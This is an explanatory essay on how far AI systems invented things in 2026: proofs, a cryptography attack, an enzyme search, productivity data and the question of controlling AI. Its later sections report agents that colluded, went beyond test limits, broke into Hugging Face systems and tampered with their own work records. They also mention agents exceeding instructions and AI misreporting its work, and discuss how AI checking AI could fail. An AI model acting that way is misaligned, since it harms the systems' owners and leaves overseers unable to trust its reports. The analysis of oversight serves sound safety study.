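In November AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an open problem in the theory of computation since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows of the table are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables there is a shortcut to the determinant, so the number of steps grows only as a power of the table's size. Nobody had found a shortcut to the permanent, and the proof means that none exists if the calculation uses only addition and multiplication, as Gil (2026) explains in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*. The proof doesn't cover the logical operations that computers can also perform on individual digits, so the more famous question of P versus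 NP is still open. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP≠VNP about four hours apart. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Anthropic's model, Claude, produced Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No mathematician had read the whole argument when Anthropic released it. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said the result went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

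Proving the Riemann hypothesis, until November the most famous open problem in mathematics, took much more human guidance. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he had himself and Claude combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and that he found the matching setting for the full problem. After that, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe". His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so one company's AI result contributed to another's.

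Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers confirmed it within about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the four things they checked:

1. The formal statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
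3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one.
4. Several proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run many of the checks. One independent checker went through the whole proof in less than half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

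Mathematicians are therefore sure the proof is correct but do not yet understand it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

An earlier result is the closest any of these systems came to choosing its own question, though a person still chose the subject. In August Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not solve the problem, but as a by-product it made progress on a related question about how the primes are distributed. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the question had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

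### Cryptography

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

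Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving its strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2⁶⁴ steps, some 18 billion billion times fewer.

The discovery did no damage because nobody had deployed HAWK. People had already designed the scheme, published it and asked others to break it, so the model had a precise target and a clear definition of success. A replacement designed by a model would be harder to judge, because a new scheme can look secure for years, as HAWK did, before someone finds a flaw.

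### Natural science

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The agents worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, roughly as many as one person works in ten years.

Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a Copenhagen team. The team had discussed that work with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

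Both sides agree that the agents found the enzymes, but they disagree about how much of the discovery was already in the instructions. Although searching a database with 950 agents is impressive either way, if people told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for and roughly where, those people had already done much of the work that Good's machine would have to do itself. The public evidence is not enough to determine how detailed the instructions were.

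The enzymes are not yet an invention, because in early October nobody knew what they did, and finding out requires laboratory work. CRISPR became valuable only when biologists learned to direct it to a chosen stretch of DNA.

### AI research

AI companies have measured how much of their own research AI does, and METR has independently measured what the models can do. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures; OpenAI and METR published theirs in November 2026.

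| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80 per cent, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 1 per cent, March 2026 | 26 per cent, August 2026 |
| Success of OpenAI's agents, unaided, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23 per cent, March 2026 | 46 per cent, October 2026 |
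| METR's time horizon for public models | About 1 hour, March 2025 | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 |

The figure for code is the least informative about invention, because an engineer can make every important decision about a program and have an AI write the code. The 26 per cent figure is more informative because it covers work that AI finished with only general direction from people. That share grew from almost nothing in five months, but people were still more closely involved in about three quarters of the work.

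OpenAI's average combines very different success rates. Its agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The average also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. It will understate progress if they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents fail. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, so OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful even though they fail more than half the time at tasks of this length.

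METR's test does not depend on what researchers choose to delegate. METR estimates that the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks than the one-hour figure, so the two are not strictly comparable. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. They are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but METR finds this progress harder to measure.

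All these measures concern work that someone has already defined. Choosing which research to pursue is harder to test, though Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes outperform human experts at predicting which ideas will succeed. They also describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so this is a much smaller achievement than proving the Riemann hypothesis would be.

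The same models can fail at ordinary work. GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. Someone has to check their work, so a team that gives a quarter of its work to AI may not finish a quarter sooner.

### Trials of productivity

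Randomised trials can measure the time saved more directly, because chance decides which tasks people do with AI. In February 2026 METR reported on a trial with experienced programmers. Those who had taken part in an earlier trial finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought they were probably too low, because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

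The earlier trial, which METR published in July 2025, covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. AI made them 19 per cent slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Both trials tested tools that are now well out of date, so they are poor evidence about the speed of programming today. Their more lasting lesson is that programmers' beliefs about their speed can differ from measurements, which is a reason not to treat the fourfold gain that engineers at Anthropic reported as a measurement.

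These trials measured programming, not discovery. A 2024 study reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, but it is not reliable evidence because MIT, where its author was a doctoral student, has said it has no confidence in the data.

### Why checking matters so much

AI systems have done best in mathematics, cryptography and programming, where a right answer is usually much easier to recognise than to find. An extreme case is the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be undone by other polynomial functions. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge set Claude Fable 5 to work on it in July 2026, after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem. Claude found a counterexample, which other mathematicians could check by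 working through the algebra, without following the reasoning behind it.

Quick checking helps AI systems in two ways. During training, a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. After training, it can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance of being right on each independent attempt. A hundred attempts will then include at least one correct answer about 87 per cent of the time. A computer that checks each answer in minutes could soon find any correct ones, but an expert who needs a month for each would take more than eight years to check all hundred.

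The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. This is plausible for AI research that has a clear score, such as training a model of the same quality with less computing power. It is less certain for choosing a research direction, since the results may take months to appear.

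Even in mathematics, some checks take a lot of work. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but checking that it is new means searching a large and badly organised literature. On Christmas morning in 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, told Quanta Magazine that he now sees AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or is going to read.

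A Lean check also covers only what is written in Lean. Torres describes research showing that the Lean proof OpenAI published for another result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, does not match the written proof beside it. A reader who wants to learn from the written proof therefore cannot rely on the Lean check.

AI is reducing the effort needed for some kinds of checking. Anthropic describes work on translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify. The theorem was already proved, so only the verification is new. If AI can do such translation routinely, more of mathematics will become easy to check.

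### Who gets the credit

The Navier–Stokes result also caused the year's most public argument about credit. OpenAI started work on the equations, which describe how fluids move, on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. A week later it announced a proof that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced that he and Alpöge had found singularities in the related Euler equations, which the field widely regarded as a step towards the same goal. Scientific American reports that the AI's approach, known as forcing, came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba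 and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Since June 2026, thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which states that credit and responsibility should go to people, not to automated systems. AI companies still credit their mathematical papers differently. OpenAI signs with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind's researchers sign their own names. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author has always filled several roles, as the person who had the idea, wrote the text, answers questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. A language model can fill some of these roles but not all of them.

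The British mathematician Timothy Gowers has pointed out that OpenAI's unit distance proof used difficult mathematics that people had produced, but he thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself. He seems right about who did the inventing, since human mathematicians also build on other people's work and still get credit for what they add. The relevant measure for Good's claim is how much people contributed to the particular result. For the unit distance problem, people supplied a list of questions and checked the answer. For the Riemann hypothesis, an expert also found the starting point and directed months of work.

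Credit will become harder to assign as AI becomes an ordinary tool. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose that AI contributed, and some authors probably use it without saying so. Hexagon, a new site for sharing mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and state how much of it they understand.

### Whether AI has made a general purpose technology

None of these inventions is a general purpose technology. The proof of VP ≠ VNP mainly establishes what one type of calculation cannot do, and the attack on HAWK removed a technology before anyone used it. The unit distance proof prompted further discoveries within days, which is one mark of a general purpose technology, but only in mathematics. If the new enzymes turn out to be as adaptable as CRISPR, they could become an invention of a method of invention in biology, though still a narrower one than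 electricity or the computer. It may be too early to tell, because these results are months old and earlier general purpose technologies took decades to show their full value.

AI systems have yet to make a general purpose technology that did not start with people. The strongest candidate is AI itself, since AI systems now contribute to their own next versions, but people invented the technology that these systems are improving. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale of AI self-improvement proposed by researchers in China. People still lead development at the lower levels, and the scale ends in what the researchers call "the last AI built by humans". Anthropic's figures suggest that its systems have moved some way up such a scale, since AI writes most of the company's code but completes only about a quarter of its research and development without close supervision.

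## Whether faster invention shows in productivity and growth

AI systems made important discoveries in 2026, but the US economy kept growing at about its usual pace. GDP rose about 2.3 per cent over the year to the third quarter. Since the population also grew a little, income per person rose by around 2 per cent, close to its average since the 1870s.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade differ much more than the recent figures do. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, and in Jones and Tonetti's fast case it passes 6 per cent. If hard-to-automate tasks hold growth back as they have in the past, growth will stay a little above 2 per cent. If AI follows the path of electricity, measured productivity could even dip while firms reorganise, and the large gains would come later.

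### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures output, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures productivity. The table gives growth in per cent a year. The productivity figures cover businesses outside farming.

| Measure | 2025 | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | Earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | About 2 | About 2.3 | 3.1 since 1947 |
| Output per hour worked | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 since 1947 |
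| Total factor productivity | 0.8 | No figure yet | 0.6 from 2007 to 2019 |

Growth in a single quarter can be misleading. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026), but at only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

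Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the same strong quarter, the fastest since 2020, because firms produced more without adding any hours. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also shows that output per hour has grown 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. The faster rate is only about the average since 1947, and the period it covers begins three years before ChatGPT was released.

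Total factor productivity is a better measure of invention than output per hour, because it leaves out gains from giving each worker more equipment. According to BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), extra equipment and other capital added 0.9 points to growth in output per hour in 2025, a more experienced and educated workforce added 0.4, and total factor productivity added the remaining 0.8. Total factor productivity had grown 1.6 per cent in 2023 and 1.5 per cent in 2024, so its growth slowed in the year when coding agents came into use.

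### How much of the growth is spending on data centres

Companies are spending heavily on AI equipment. First estimates for the third quarter of 2026 show that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent, while home building shrank (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

Much of this money goes abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a firm spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, statisticians record $100 million of investment and subtract $70 million of imports, so GDP rises by $30 million.

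Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the third quarter, computer and software investment added about as much to US growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Analysts cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimated that the imports reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points, and noted that firms were buying early to avoid a tariff due in December. On those figures, AI equipment and software added roughly 1.5 points to growth before subtracting imports and close to nothing after.

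That calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States, and indirect effects, which go in both directions. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that stock market gains, largely due to AI, are holding up consumer spending. But he also argues that data centres are taking builders away from other projects, and that construction of other business premises has been falling since the start of 2025. Nobody has a precise figure for the total effect.

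Separating spending from productivity doesn't completely answer the question either, because strong spending can raise measured productivity. When demand is high, a half-empty restaurant fills up and each waiter serves more people, though nobody has invented anything. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Li (2026) calls it a key question whether recent gains are lasting benefits of AI or a temporary boost from investment and from working existing staff and equipment harder.

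### Two forecasts from 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. His method relies on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. If some activity makes up 10 per cent of the economy and a new technology cuts its cost by 20 per cent, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 2 per cent. Acemoglu applied this to AI as follows:

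1. AI could affect tasks that make up about 20 per cent of the economy.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy.
3. In experiments AI cut labour costs by about 27 per cent. Since labour is a little over half of all costs, the total saving is about 14.4 per cent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year.

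He then lowered the total to about 0.53 per cent, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied by putting their own reading of the evidence into the same formula. They estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. They expected falling computing costs to make AI profitable for many more tasks. A comparison with the surges in productivity that followed electricity and computers suggested a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

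The forecasts differ about tenfold because the formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each input produce a large difference in the result. If AI could affect 60 per cent of the economy instead of 20, half of those uses were profitable, and they cut labour costs by 40 per cent, the gain would be about 6.4 per cent over ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's median.

Acemoglu's estimate of how many tasks AI will affect now looks too low because it is based on the AI of 2023, which could not work alone for hours. More fundamentally, his formula counts only savings on work people already do. It leaves out the effects of anything AI invents, so even a perfect forecast of this kind would not test Good's claim.

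### What economists have measured so far

Economists have found clear effects of AI in particular settings but hardly any in the economy as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve Board staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude from analysis mostly completed in June 2026 that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity growth probably has causes that were already at work before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

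The strongest positive sign is in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Since generative AI arrived, output per hour there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the rest of the economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But software firms cut staff after the pandemic, which can raise output per hour even without AI. The sector also produces only about a twentieth of GDP, so even if its productivity grew 5 percentage points a year faster, productivity growth in the whole economy would rise by only about 0.25 points.

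The same arithmetic explains a result from the bank Goldman Sachs. Its analysts found no link between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30 per cent in two specific uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. If such uses make up 2 per cent of all costs, a 30 per cent gain in them raises total productivity by only about half a per cent.

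Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on which firms a survey covers. In March 2026 about 17 per cent of US firms used it, according to a nationally representative Census Bureau survey of 200,000 firms. The consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent a few months earlier. Baily and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the many large corporations in McKinsey's sample, since large firms use AI far more than small ones.

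Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, even for tasks where their colleagues use it. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed perceived larger productivity gains from AI than the measured gains, much as METR found with programmers. The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, more than from cutting costs, which is limited evidence that AI is helping ordinary firms develop new products.

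### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He asked whether computing can easily replace the other things people buy and the other inputs firms use. If it can, ever cheaper computing should make up a growing share of the economy and speed up growth, and signs of this should already be visible in several economic statistics.

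| What should be happening | Nordhaus's finding | Newer US data |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a larger share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper | No | No comparable update |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.6 per cent in 2023 to 0.8 in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Labour's share was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
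| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No | Capital grew 2.7 per cent in 2025 and output 2.6 |
| Computers and software become a larger part of capital | Yes | Investment in computers is growing about three times as fast as business investment as a whole |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No | Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 |
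| Wages grow faster and faster | No | Hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

Wages are on the list because workers in Nordhaus's model have more and more machines to work with, which makes each hour of their labour more valuable. He calculated that even the two trends that pointed towards a singularity would take about a century to reach it, as Roberts (2026) recalls in *AI*.

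The newer data move further towards a singularity on those two tests but still fail the others. The result for capital's share is ambiguous, because that share counts everything that does not go to workers, including profits, and labour's share had been falling for years before generative AI. Profits per unit of output at US corporations outside finance rose 18.7 per cent over the year to the third quarter, according to the BLS. Unusually high profits could therefore explain some of capital's record share, even if machines have taken over few new tasks.

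The rise in computer prices is also less discouraging than it looks, because it comes from data centre demand outrunning what chip factories can make, while chip designs keep improving. Still, a feedback loop in which machines build more machines depends on equipment getting cheaper, and AI companies are currently making it more expensive for one another.

### Why the data cannot decide yet

Most of the gains economists have forecast are too small to detect quickly. If productivity growth varies by about one point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, it would take about eight years of data to distinguish the 0.7-point gain that Aghion and Bunel forecast from chance, and about 800 years to detect Acemoglu's 0.07. An extra 5 points would be obvious within a year. So the data show that explosive growth has not started, but they cannot show which of the more moderate forecasts is right.

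Revisions to productivity figures also make AI's effect hard to detect. BLS first estimated that output per hour grew 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the figure to 2.4. This 0.3-point revision is more than four times the effect that Acemoglu expects AI to have in a year.

Economists also don't know what would have happened without AI. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past 150 years may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest to keep it at 2 per cent. If so, growth could depend on AI even if the growth rate never rises.

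The official statistics miss some of the gains, too. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that the US accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to estimate its effects indirectly. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the results depend on their assumptions about timing. Other gains hardly appear in GDP at all:

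- Statisticians value much research at what it costs. A laboratory that makes ten times as many discoveries on the same budget records about the same output.
- A free chatbot adds very little to GDP, however useful people find it.
- Longer and healthier lives are not part of GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that better health and clean energy could turn out to matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

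Waiting will answer only part of this question, because Jones and Tonetti's three paths would look alike for decades if past trends continue. But much faster economic growth by 2030 would be strong evidence against the slow projections.

### What would separate the positions soonest

Financial markets could react before productivity statistics do. If people expected to be far richer in ten years, they would have less reason to save, and firms would want to borrow more to invest, so interest rates after inflation would rise sharply. The rate on ten-year US government bonds has risen about one percentage point in a year. Baker says most commentators attribute the rise mainly to AI spending, but he is not sure they are right, because investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Either way, a one-point rise is far too small to suggest that investors expect growth of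 30 per cent.

Among the official statistics, productivity outside computing would probably be the most informative. Software firms could become much more productive while the rest of the economy stayed the same, as economists would expect from Baumol's cost disease. Explosive growth also needs machines to do physical work. There is no sign of that yet in US manufacturing, where output per hour fell 0.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019, compared with an average of 2 per cent since 1987. If productivity in factories, construction and hospitals began to grow by several per cent a year, the argument that weak links hold back growth would look much less convincing.

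Capital's share of income is most useful alongside productivity. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, cheaper machines reduce capital's share unless machines keep taking over new tasks. If the share and total factor productivity both rose quickly for several years, automation would probably be advancing fast enough to overcome the tasks that hold back output. If only the share rose, higher profits would be a likelier explanation. The share of income that goes to the owners of computers is a more specific test, and it would have to pass its late-1990s peak to show that computing is taking over work faster than it gets cheaper.

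None of these signs would reveal an intelligence explosion confined to AI laboratories, because software could improve very quickly for a year or more before factories changed. Evidence of one would have to come from the laboratories' own records, especially on whether their algorithms improve faster in periods when they are not adding chips or staff. For invention in general, an early sign could come from medicine. If AI-discovered drugs began to pass Phase 2 trials much more often than other drugs, machines would have become better at the step where most new medicines fail, years before the AI-discovered drugs could add anything to GDP.

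## What people would still have to supply

Growth statistics cannot show whether people still need to invent, because that depends partly on what counts as a need. People need to supply something if they would be much worse off without it and no machine can reliably supply it. It is only a preference if a machine could do the job just as well but people do it anyway because they enjoy it or want it from one another.

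### The circle in Good's condition

Good's machine would be the last invention people need only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* In 1959 he had written that handing science over to machines could lead to Utopia or human extinction, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

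Good expected the machine to explain how to control it. If the machine already aims to help its builders, its answer is probably honest, but then the builders had most of the control they needed before they asked. If it doesn't aim to help them, it could offer a method that looks sound but contains a flaw they would never find. The builders can't learn which kind of machine they have by asking it, so they have to find out some other way.

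The word "enough" makes the problem slightly less circular, because a machine needs less docility to answer questions in a closed laboratory than to run a company's computers unsupervised. Builders could start with a laboratory machine and use its answers to work towards one that can run unsupervised. But they would have to make the laboratory machine docile enough without its help.

The machine could still be people's last invention if they work out that first step before they build it. If they build it first, they will have at least one more invention to make. They may need a new one for each generation of machines, because a method that controls one machine might fail on a more capable successor.

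### Whether AI can help to control AI

One hope is that progress in AI will itself produce the methods for controlling AI. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI systems, working on their own, found better ways than human experts did to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This safety research problem stands in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. Researchers can score each method in such experiments because they know the right answers and keep them out of the training. People supervising a machine far beyond their own abilities would have no such answers.

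People don't need to trust an AI's advice if they can check it independently. Hardly anyone understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer confirmed every step. If a machine could give a proof that a computer could check, showing that its successor would never exceed its instructions, the machine's own aims would not matter. However, the volunteers who checked the Riemann proof first had to confirm that the code correctly stated the hypothesis. Nobody has formally stated what it means to stay within instructions in every situation, so a machine cannot yet prove that its successor would do so.

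Without proofs, people would have to use AI systems to check other AI systems. Chan and colleagues say no one yet knows how to do this reliably, and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. A system with bad aims could also pass them on by tampering with the development of its successor. If each generation of AI checks the next, and each check has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that ten in a row work is about 60 per cent. During an intelligence explosion, ten generations might pass quickly.

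People could step in to correct mistakes, but only if they still knew how. Chan and colleagues point out that people who take less part in AI research lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Some threats also develop faster than people can put protections in place. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

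AI-assisted research therefore reduces the safety work people have to do, but they still have to supply a first system they have good reason to trust and a way to recognise success.

### How reliable AI agents were in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI assigned about 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Many of them instead worked together, went beyond the limits of the tests, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues report that these agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. METR, which investigated, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, so a machine can evidently act far outside its instructions without hostile aims.

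The tampering is most relevant to Good's condition, because people cannot learn how to control a machine from its own account if that account is unreliable. Besides the trouble at OpenAI, Chan and colleagues cite incident reports from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

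OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in late September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company now uses. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company was also reviewing cases from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Those cases did not appear to have revealed any private information. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

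On 28 September OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Inventors need persistence because most attempts fail, so the same trait could make a machine better at inventing and harder to control.

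Developers are still inventing the methods for judging whether a model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on a leading model. Ideally each would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. In November four outside organisations began sending assessors into the company to check its models and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

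Incident reports do not show how often agents misbehave, because they leave out the agents that behaved well. But a single serious failure by a far more capable machine could be too many, and nobody can yet rule one out. For now, people have to supply better methods of control.

### Limits that people choose

People could also stay in control by deciding not to build machines too far beyond them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it had exactly the aims they intended. On that view, limits would be useful even if safety research succeeded.

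OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

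A limit on how far AI may surpass people would restrict the building of Good's machine. While the limit held, people would have to keep deciding whether the evidence justified the next step, but they would not necessarily keep inventing. A machine slightly better than the best scientists, and cheaper, would leave no need for human scientists. They would stay necessary only if the limit kept AI below human ability in some part of research, which Altman and Brockman do not propose.

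Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, and what would happen if one did not. Those gaps are serious because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Governments may not help, since President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

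A limit also needs a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

Here L, the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

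On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that companies need shared measures and writes that they must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But perplexity depends only on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not on the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

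Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much this matters, using models anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52 per cent as fast (likely range 35 to 75 per cent) as the scores of the best downloadable models overall. If perplexity could not improve, five years of progress might therefore take about ten. The delay could be shorter, because companies would put more effort into the stages the limit did not cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

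A limit based on perplexity may still be better than one based on computing power alone. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

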